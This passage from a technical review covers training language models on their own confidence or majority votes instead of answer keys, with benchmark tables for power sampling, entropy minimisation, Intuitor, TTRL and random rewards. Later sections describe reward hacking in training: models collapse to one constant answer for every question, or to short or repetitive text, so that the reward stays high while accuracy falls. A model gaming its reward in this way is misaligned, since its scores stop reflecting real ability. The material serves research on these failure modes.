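Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. They take the eight most likely next tokens, sample eight short continuations after each, and choose a token according to the formula, correcting for the bias that so few samples cause. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, this cut the time per question from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution with a different method and did at least as well as the original sampler in 13 of 16 tests.

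### Gains and failures of power sampling

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Ji and colleagues report on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. Where a method uses an exponent or a temperature, the exponent is 4 or, equivalently, the temperature is 0.25. The last column gives results for a version of the model trained by GRPO with verifiable rewards on mathematics problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Vote over 16 | Power, original | Power, faster | GRPO |
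|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 28.2 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 78.9 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.4 | 38.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 46.2 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GPQA | 33.3 | 43.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 36.4 | 33.3 |

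Power sampling clearly improves on ordinary sampling from these models, and on mathematics it comes within a few points of training with an answer key. But much of the improvement is available with less compute. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, lowering the temperature gives 19 of the 25 points that the original power sampler gains, and a vote over 16 samples scores higher than GRPO and both power samplers. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so differences of three or four points on it could be due to chance.

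Power sampling also works for programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, Karan and Du used it to raise Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's score from 21.3% to 73.2%, while low-temperature sampling reached 58.5%. The GRPO model scored only 13.4%, lower than before training, so it is a weak baseline for this benchmark.

Sharpening by sampling also preserved more variety than training did. Ji and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 100 MATH-500 questions and counted duplicate answers. The duplicate rate was 58% at low temperature, 63% with power sampling and 83% for the GRPO model. In pass@k tests, the power sampler solved about as many problems as the base model when given enough attempts, while the GRPO model solved fewer.

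Accuracy peaked at a sharpening exponent of about 4 in both papers, and Ji and colleagues found that 8 was too high. Karan and Du accept that maximising likelihood outright does not necessarily give the best reasoning.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few high-entropy tokens, so they concentrate the rewriting there. If they are right, the method works largely by changing which option is taken at Wang and colleagues' forking tokens, based on how probable the rest of the text would be.

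Selecting for confidence seems to help less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's sampler to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and below greedy decoding at 11.1%. On the 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding, which needs only one pass. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

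## Training a model to raise its own confidence

EM-INF and power sampling favour probable text each time the model answers, without changing its weights. Training builds the same preference into the weights, so ordinary sampling then favours probable text more strongly. In May 2025, four papers described training with the model's own confidence as the only reward. Three of them reported accuracy close to that of training with an answer key, but other researchers soon questioned what the gains consisted of.

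### The training loop

Intuitor, a method from Zhao and colleagues, uses a typical training loop. The model writes seven responses to each of 128 problems that come without answers. The program computes the self-certainty of every response, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the average for their problem. The updated model is then used both to answer the next 128 problems and to score those responses. One pass through the 7,500 training problems of MATH takes 59 updates.

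Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the reward is the log-probability of the answer. The reward is then −0.51 for A and −0.92 for B. A plain gradient step on the two logits, with a step size of one, raises the probability of A to 0.65 and changes the rewards to −0.44 and −1.04. The gap between them grows from 0.41 to 0.60, which makes the next step in the same direction larger. The update is the same whether or not A is correct. Accuracy therefore rises on problems where the model's most probable answer is right and falls on the others, and the overall change depends on the balance between the two.

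### Origins in semi-supervised learning

Agarwal and colleagues trace the idea to *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, a 2004 paper by Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio. In semi-supervised learning, a classifier has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Entropy minimisation adds a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = (error on labelled examples) + λ · (average entropy of the predictions on unlabelled examples)

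The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. A classifier is least certain near its decision boundary, where it switches from one class to the other, so lowering the entropy moves the boundary into a region with few unlabelled examples. This helps if the classes form separate clusters, as photographs of cats and of aeroplanes might. It does harm if many examples lie near the true boundary. For example, many people are close to 170 cm tall, so if a classifier sorts people into those above and below that height, minimising entropy would shift its boundary to a height that fewer people have.

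Language-model training drops the labelled term, so no labelled examples constrain the boundary. Unlike a classifier, which can't change the examples it receives, a language model writes the text it is scored on, so it can lower its entropy by writing something more predictable. The assumption about sparse gaps also doesn't obviously carry over, because a page of wrong algebra can be just as typical of the model's output as a page of correct algebra. Agarwal and colleagues rely on a simpler assumption, that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident.

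### EM-FT, EM-RL and RENT

Agarwal and colleagues tested two ways of training on entropy. EM-FT, where FT stands for fine-tuning, samples one response to each problem, treats its text as fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the sum of its token entropies. EM-RL samples four responses and uses reinforcement learning with one of two rewards:

EM-RL-token: r = −Σₜ H(pₜ)

EM-RL-sequence: r = Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)

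A model can lower its entropy by becoming more confident at each point in the text it already writes, or by writing more of the text in which it is already confident. EM-FT trains only the first change, and EM-RL-token trains only the second. EM-RL-sequence trains both. Its expected reward is the negative of the trajectory entropy, and its average gradient is the sum of the other two methods' gradients.

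They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems and Eurus-2-7B-SFT on 25,000 programming problems. GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that compares each response with the average of the others, used verifiable rewards on the same problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Training | Uses answers | Mathematics | Programming |
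|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | yes | 25.7 | 18.3 |
| GRPO | yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Reward for agreeing with the other responses | no | 40.7 | – |
| EM-FT | no | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL-sequence | no | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL-token | no | 42.9 | 27.0 |

EM-RL-token came within a point of RLOO in both mathematics and programming. EM-FT did nearly as well in mathematics with about a thirteenth of the computation, but hardly helped with programming. Agarwal and colleagues stopped every reinforcement-learning run early based on its results on a validation set, so the procedure presumably still needed some problems with known answers.

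RENT, Prabhudesai and colleagues' method, rewards a response with the negative of its mean token entropy, which is EM-RL-token's reward divided by length. They reported improvements for Qwen and Mistral models of several sizes on benchmarks from grade-school mathematics to graduate-level science. They also found that confidence in the final answer tracks accuracy most closely, which suggests rewarding only the end of a response. But Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode gave its answer tokens a probability of almost 1 whether they were right or wrong, so such a reward would differ little between responses.

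### One problem and ten updates

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on a single problem. Like EM-FT, it directly minimizes the mean token entropy of the model's own responses, using ten updates with a batch of 64 each. The next table compares the trained model's scores, in per cent, with those of two models that another group trained on verifiable rewards.

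| Training | Problems | Updates | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | – | – | 53.0 | 11.0 | 17.2 | 44.1 | 31.3 |
| Entropy minimisation | 1 | 10 | 78.8 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 70.3 | 56.0 |
| Verifiable reward | 1,200 | 1,000 | 78.6 | 33.8 | 41.6 | 62.5 | 54.1 |
| Verifiable reward | 1 | 1,000 | 78.6 | 36.0 | 43.7 | 61.9 | 55.1 |

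The lead over verifiable rewards comes from AMC 2023, a small set of competition problems. On OlympiadBench, entropy minimisation was behind.

The method also needs labels, although its loss does not use them. Gao and colleagues chose the problem by sampling many responses to each candidate and picking one that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which requires an answer key. The problem they print asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The key lists 12.8 miles per hour, but the exact answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. Entropy minimisation doesn't use the key, so this error could affect only the choice of problem.

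A larger concern is that average scores differed by as much as a factor of two across 16 random seeds with identical settings. Gao and colleagues trained 13,440 models and preferred a sampling temperature of 0.5 for the reported results because it produced more variable outcomes and so a higher peak, even though higher temperatures gave a better average. A developer who trained one model could expect less than the table suggests, and choosing the best of many runs again requires problems with known answers.

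After about ten updates, accuracy began to fall while the loss kept improving. Gao and colleagues conclude that entropy minimisation shapes the model's distribution without teaching it anything. Their trained models did best when they chose the most likely token at every step and got worse as the sampling temperature rose, which fits that conclusion.

### Intuitor's results

Zhao and colleagues trained models of several sizes and families on MATH, once with self-certainty and once with GRPO and the correct answers. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on held-out MATH problems and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems not used in training.

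| Model | MATH, before | MATH, GRPO | MATH, Intuitor | Code, before | Code, GRPO | Code, Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
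| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

On mathematics, Intuitor scored within three points of GRPO on every model, and it learned faster at first. After ten updates, Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.8% on MATH with Intuitor and 59.6% with GRPO. Its final score with Intuitor was 61.2%, so all of the improvement came in the first ten updates, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

Gains of this size are hard to explain, because GRPO only compares answers to the same problem, and confidence is poor at separating the right ones from the wrong ones. On the post-trained models that Zhou and colleagues tested, token entropy was close to chance at this, and self-certainty was only somewhat better. Confidence may separate a base model's responses better, or much of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning.

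### Learning the answer format

A grading program usually looks for the final answer in a particular place, such as a box requested in the prompt. If the model writes the right number elsewhere, or reaches its length limit before the box, the program counts the response as wrong. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues separated correctness from format by sorting Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH-500 at three points during training on an internal reward.

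| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 205 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 206 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 | 261 |

In the first 20 updates, accuracy by the usual measure rose by 28 problems, but the number of problems the model actually solved went from 291 to 289. The measured gain came only from the model no longer putting right answers in the wrong place. (The paper's total for the last row is 235 right answers, apparently because the totals for right and wrong answers were swapped.) Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to shorter responses with fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which let the model reach the answer box within the length limit.

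This analysis covers one model and one benchmark, but Intuitor's starting scores suggest the same thing. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 55.3% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B solved 67.3%. Qwen3-14B solved 79.4% of MATH-500 but only 48.0% of the far easier GSM8K. Such differences make sense only if the models were failing at the form of the task. Intuitor raised the two low GSM8K scores to 87.3% and 86.4%, and much of that gain must come from correcting this failure. Zhao and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and they list better instruction-following among the method's benefits.

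GRPO that rewards correct answers also teaches format, so part of its gain on these models also comes from learning format. This makes the gain easier to match with a confidence reward.

### Baselines that start too low

If a starting score is low because of how the researchers ran the test, a change of settings might raise it without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this objection in 2025 after checking seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, three of them on confidence rewards. In most of the seven, the untrained models scored well below the results published by Qwen's developers or in a standardised evaluation. In several cases, the untrained model's published score was higher than the score the paper reported after training. The ordinary remedies they list include a better prompt, more reliable extraction of answers, the recommended temperature and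 a few worked examples in the prompt.

The experiments described so far support this. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.8% on MATH-500 in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 53.0% in Gao and colleagues' and 63.0% in Li and colleagues' work on the endogenous reward. Ji and colleagues raised the score from 49.6% to 69.0% just by lowering the temperature. The standardised evaluation gives about 64%. From that baseline, EM-FT's score of 67.2% is a gain of about 3 points instead of 23, EM-RL-token's 70.8% a gain of about 7 instead of 27, and one-shot entropy minimisation's 78.8% a gain of about 15 instead of 26.

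These smaller figures may understate the gains, because better settings could raise the trained model's score as well, and Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without retesting the trained models. They also concede that some of Qwen's official scores come from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models didn't have. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat what better settings achieve without extra training. The critique therefore makes the size of the gains uncertain but doesn't show that they are zero. Comparisons between two rewards in the same experiment are less affected, because both trained models start from the same model and take the same test.

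### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, varying only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Response earns a reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
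| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a boxed answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about the response, so the improvement must have come from the model itself. Shao and colleagues found that one source was its use of Python code in solutions. Before training, 65% of solutions contained code, which the model could not run. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Every reward except the one for correct answers increased the share with code overall, and random rewards raised it to 95.6%. When correct answers were rewarded, the share rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

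Code doesn't help every model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.9% with code and 61.5% without it, and nearly all of its improvement came from problems on which it stopped using code. In both models, much of the gain came from using the better of two existing habits more often. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points.

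Random rewards can favour one habit over another, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the limit that GRPO places on each change. GRPO typically stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the probability passes 1.2 times its old value. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, so it never applies, because no probability can exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.1 reaches the limit at 0.12. Random rewards can therefore raise common tokens freely but rare ones only slightly, and over many updates the model drifts towards what it already did most. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the steady gain disappeared and results varied by chance from run to run. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced the drift in a much simpler setting, a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO moved towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while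 the standard policy-gradient method did not.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes training on random rewards under the limit as mainly changing the model's entropy, with no useful information in the reward. If so, random rewards can act as a weak, accidental form of confidence training, and both methods can benefit from the same existing habits in the model.

The results were weaker on new questions. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data was collected, the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and training on correct answers had a clear advantage. Memorisation could explain part of this. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, suggests in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that Qwen2.5-Math may have been trained on benchmark questions with altered numbers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026)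 argues from the model's internal workings that spurious rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models don't reflect real improvements in capability.

### Other model families

Zhao and colleagues partly answer these doubts. Training Qwen2.5-3B on random rewards made its performance much worse, so noise can't explain Intuitor's gain on that model. They didn't test a reward for format alone, which would be a more informative control given what Zhang and colleagues found.

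Intuitor's strongest case is OLMo-2. Its developers have published its training data, which makes contamination easier to check, and Shao and colleagues found that the model improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Intuitor nevertheless raised its MATH score by 7.0 points, compared with 7.2 for GRPO. Qwen's peculiarities can't easily explain this gain, although better formatting could still have contributed.

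Results on Llama models are mixed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 4.0 points on MATH with Intuitor and 5.8 with GRPO, but when Lu and colleagues trained the same model on self-certainty for longer, its accuracy fell to zero. The base version of this model started near zero and did not improve with Intuitor, probably because it couldn't follow the chat format. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Agarwal and colleagues found that entropy minimisation raised average mathematics accuracy from 19.6% to at most 20.5%, while RLOO with correct answers reached 25.6%. One-shot entropy minimisation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 23.6% to 24.3%.

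Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks some reasoning habits that Qwen already has, which makes its confidence a less reliable guide. The gap between 20.5% and 25.6% fits this explanation, because the Llama model could still learn from an answer key when it gained almost nothing from its own confidence. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise connects such surprising results in reinforcement learning to how well the model already fits the task. Agarwal and colleagues also found that entropy minimisation barely helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predict a person's values from that person's earlier statements, a task outside mathematics and code. Its accuracy rose from 65.9% to between 66.0% and 66.3%.

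### Transfer from mathematics to code

Zhao and colleagues also defend Intuitor by showing that it improves programming after training only on mathematics. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on LiveCodeBench from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the same model scored 8.5% after training with GRPO. They suggest that self-certainty rewards the whole response, including the reasoning, whereas an answer key rewards only the result.

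This advantage depends on the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weight of 0.005, the score was 15.3%, but it was 9.0% with a weight of 0.0001 and 8.1% with no penalty, both slightly below the untrained model. On the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, Intuitor and GRPO were within a point of each other. Intuitor's lead was steadier on CRUXEval, an output-prediction benchmark. It scored 41.6% against GRPO's 34.1% with Qwen2.5-3B and led by about four points with the two larger models, though it trailed with the smallest.

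Zhao and colleagues also ran Intuitor on programming problems. Qwen2.5-3B reached 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, the same score as after training on mathematics, so the gain does not seem to be programming knowledge. In a sample of ten problems, the model first learned to produce valid code and only later began to explain its approach before writing the program. Learning to produce valid code is another case of learning the format. Explaining the approach first could be a real improvement in how the model works, but it uses an ability to reason in words that the model already had.

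### Pass@1 and pass@k

If training only makes a model use its existing abilities more readily, it should raise pass@1 but not pass@k for large k. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Yue and co-workers that found this pattern in mathematics and code after training with verifiable rewards. The Decoder reported that the models in this research became more efficient but could solve a narrower range of problems. In the same article, Lambert said the finding was expected, because reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's samples while making a single attempt more effective.

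Internal rewards should do worse than an answer key on pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. An answer key can reinforce a correct answer that the model rarely gives, while a confidence reward tends to suppress it. Suppose a model answers two problems correctly 70% of the time and a third 20% of the time, always giving the same wrong answer otherwise. If training squares the probabilities and rescales them, the success rates become 84%, 84% and 6%. Average pass@1 rises from 53% to 58%, but average pass@8 falls from 94% to 79% because the model now rarely solves the third problem.

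Direct measurements are scarce. The main results for EM-FT, EM-RL, one-shot entropy minimisation and Intuitor are all single-response accuracies, which can't distinguish the two kinds of improvement. Zhao and colleagues did track how much correctness varied among responses to the same problem. This variation fell to a similar level during training with Intuitor and with GRPO, so the responses to each problem were becoming more uniformly right or uniformly wrong, which makes extra attempts less useful.

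Power sampling also sharpens the distribution, but Ji and colleagues found that it solved about as many problems as the base model when given enough attempts, so the loss may be smaller in practice than in the example. Cheng and colleagues, however, did the opposite of confidence training by adding a bonus for uncertain choices to a verifiable reward, and with PPO this raised both pass@1 and pass@256.

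A rise in pass@k under an internal reward wouldn't show that the model had learned to solve new problems either, unless the grading ignored format. If a base model puts some of its right answers in the wrong place, those attempts are marked wrong, and correcting the placement alone can raise pass@k for moderate k. Agarwal and colleagues describe entropy minimisation as drawing out abilities from pretraining, and recommend it as a baseline for judging how much other training methods add.

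## Why training on confidence ends in collapse

The gains from training on confidence usually come early. If training continues, the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, often below its starting level. Researchers call this collapse. One cause is that each update strengthens whatever the model already favours, but that alone would only make accuracy level off. Accuracy falls because the model also learns changes that raise the reward on every problem at once, such as giving shorter responses, repeating text or giving the same answer to every question.

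### Confidence rewards lower entropy

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues analysed three rewards: negative mean token entropy, mean log-probability and self-certainty. They started from an approximation for how one update changes the entropy at a single position:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log p(a), Δz(a))

Here Δz(a) is the change in the logit of token a, and the covariance is over tokens drawn from the model. If the update raises the logits of tokens that are already probable, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

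For self-certainty, the change in a token's logit is proportional to p(a) − 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With four tokens and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the logits change in proportion to 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, so the distribution becomes more peaked. Token entropy needs no approximation, because the average reward is the negative of the model's entropy. For mean log-probability, Zhang and colleagues treated a whole response as one action and argued that the reward favours responses that are already probable.

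These proofs simplify real training. Two of them assume that each logit can change independently, whereas a network's logits all depend on shared weights. The proof for self-certainty also differentiates the score directly, as EM-FT does with entropy. GRPO instead treats the score as a constant and reinforces responses with high scores.

The proof for mean log-probability holds only if responses have similar lengths. Suppose a 5-token response has a summed log-probability of −5 and a 100-token response has −10. Their means are −1 and −0.1, so the longer response gets the higher reward even though it is less probable. In the experiments, however, entropy fell steadily under all three rewards, and its curve closely tracked the reward curve.

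### How voting amplifies the leading answer

A fall in entropy doesn't show which answers gain probability. He et al. worked out which ones do under majority voting, using the method from *TTRL* (2025). TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model can train on the same questions it has to answer. The model writes several responses to a question that has no answer key. Responses that give the most common answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.

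He and colleagues modelled each update as a search for the policy that maximises

(expected reward) − β · KL(new policy ‖ current policy)

The solution multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If the majority answer has a share p before the update, its share afterwards is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

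Each full step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the majority answer's share rises from 0.40 to 0.64 after one full step, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three.

The calculation is the same whether that answer is right or wrong. Accuracy on the problem rises from 40% to 93% if the answer is right, but falls to about 3% if it is wrong and the right answer starts with a 30% share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already presented a similar result, in which a majority reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1.

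He et al. argue that other internal rewards have the same effect, but they give only a proof sketch. The sketch requires that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. They acknowledge that self-certainty does not meet this condition, and the example with 5 and 100 tokens shows that mean log-probability can violate it too.

### Testing the theorem

He and colleagues state a theorem that the majority answer's share converges to 1 at a geometric rate of e^(−1/β). With β = 1, the probability left for other answers would shrink to 37% of its previous size at each step. Their stated assumptions, that the majority answer never changes and that its share grows at every step, don't guarantee convergence to 1, let alone at that rate. For example, a share that starts at 0.40 and halves its distance to 0.50 at each step (0.45, 0.475, ...) grows forever without reaching 0.50.

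The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the full-step target. The share then does converge to 1. If each update covers a fraction η, the remaining probability eventually shrinks at each step by a factor of

1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

This factor equals e^(−1/β) only if η = 1, so the stated rate applies only to full steps. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.94, and reducing the remaining probability tenfold takes about 35 steps instead of two or three. Even full steps approach the stated rate gradually. In the worked example, successive steps multiply the remaining probability by 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41.

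Actual training takes partial steps. He and colleagues checked the theorem on four problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 responses per update. On one problem, the leading answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth, 91.1% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The direction matched the theorem, but the speed varied. The answer's odds grew by about 18% a step over the first ten steps, 61% a step between steps 15 and 20, and 14% a step after that. The other three problems followed similar curves.

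The majority answer stayed the same throughout these tests, but ordinary training uses far fewer responses, typically eight. An answer that makes up 12.7% of responses is missing from a sample of eight about a third of the time, so another answer can easily win the early votes and become the one that training strengthens.

The formula also computes the KL penalty relative to the current model, so the limit on change resets at every step. A penalty tied to the original model would hold the share at 0.64 in the worked example, as long as the vote stayed the same. He et al. used no penalty in their standard runs. When they added one with β = 0.005, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. The short delay is unsurprising, because at that β the formula would let the odds grow by a factor of e^200.

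A more important limitation of the theorem is that it considers each problem separately. If every problem converged on its initial majority answer, accuracy would settle at the model's initial majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than that of a single response. Real training can do better or worse than this. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote started at 66.4% on MATH-500, and that after TTRL its single responses were more accurate than this on average. Models that collapse, however, can end up less accurate than before training. Both outcomes require training on one problem to affect the model's answers to others.

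### Reward rises while accuracy falls

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses to each of 64 problems per update. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, training on majority votes at first matched or exceeded training on correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. The majority-vote rewards also agreed less and less often with the rewards an answer key would have given.

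Further experiments varied four training settings for five internal rewards. With majority voting, the model collapsed within 180 steps when it used 32 responses per problem and within 220 when it used 16, but it stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A larger vote identifies the leading answer more reliably, so training strengthens that answer more consistently.

The model did worse when it trained on old rewards for too long. With each batch split into 64 successive updates, the model had changed by the time it reached most of the responses, and it collapsed within 20 steps. Sampling at a higher temperature delayed the decline but lowered peak performance. With the most stable combination of settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

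He et al. conclude that tuning affects only when collapse happens. Their results mostly support this, with exceptions. Self-certainty did not collapse when they added a KL penalty, and it stayed stable regardless of the number of responses, though it barely improved the model. Training on very small datasets also avoided collapse. The tuning experiments used only one small base model, so they don't establish that collapse is inevitable for every model.

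In an extreme test, He and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, kept the majority answers fixed, and updated the model 1,024 times on those responses. The reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three competition sets dropped to zero. Becoming certain of the majority answers should not by itself have ruined the model's answers to other problems, some of which it could solve before.

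### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. trained the same base model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, using mean log-probability as the reward, and tracked whether its greedy answer was correct. In 22 cases, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model grew more confident. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct, which the reward does not measure.

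They also trained the model on six problems, again one at a time, for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right. But these were the same two that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model's confidence already favored the right answer on both, so a general increase in confidence could easily have been enough to change its answers. Two randomly chosen problems would have made a fairer test.

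Another experiment used 32 problems on which nearly all the majority votes were wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority votes were right, yet the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. Training on wrong answers can therefore help on other problems, either by improving the format of responses or strengthening useful habits of reasoning.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

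Wilson and colleagues explain such gains by the fact that each update combines the changes computed from many problems in a batch and applies them to the same weights. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem and matters mainly if other wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

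To measure this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses, then compared their directions with that of an update from correct answers. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Even two updates from correct answers differ if they come from different problems, so the team corrected for this noise. The table shows their results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

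| Reward | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, 20% flipped at random | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, 20% flipped according to response length | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, 31% flipped according to response length | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | 0.90 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | 0.97 |
| Response length | −0.42 |

Random errors cancel out, but the same number of errors can reverse the update if they all favour short responses. Wrong majority votes behaved like random errors on all five models in the study. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had wrong majority answers, and the update still raised expected accuracy on 82% of them. Self-certainty was less accurate partly because it favours responses of certain lengths on every problem.

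This account fits the early gains and also suggests why training eventually fails. Mistakes about particular problems tend to cancel across a batch, but the effects of a habit that earns a higher reward on every problem add up. Wilson and colleagues analysed a single model over 20 steps and stopped before that failure, but even there the errors built up slightly faster from step to step than random ones would. Training on correct answers raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes.

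### The same answer to every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority-vote training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO problems. Each update used 32 responses to each of 16 problems. Accuracy on three competition sets rose for 400 to 600 steps, reached about 75% of the final accuracy from training on correct answers, and then fell. When the fall began, agreement among the responses and the model's KL divergence from its starting point both increased suddenly.

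After the collapse, the responses consisted of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal for the reward, because when all responses end in the same answer, each one matches the majority and earns 1.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. In one, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both times it then gives 0 as the final answer and receives the full reward. The model could still do at least some of the reasoning but had stopped using it to answer.

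A constant answer is an easier way to reach agreement than solving problems, because the model only has to learn it once, whereas it would have to solve each new problem correctly. Once all the responses to a question agree, they earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the reward no longer pushes the model to change back.

Token entropy does not reliably warn of this kind of collapse. He et al. saw entropy fall during majority-vote training, but Shafayat et al. found very high entropy in the collapsed model's text. The vote covers only the final answer, so the reward does not limit how random the preceding text becomes.

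### Short responses and repeated text

Rewards that score the text itself lead to different failures. He et al. compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings separately for each, and found three patterns.

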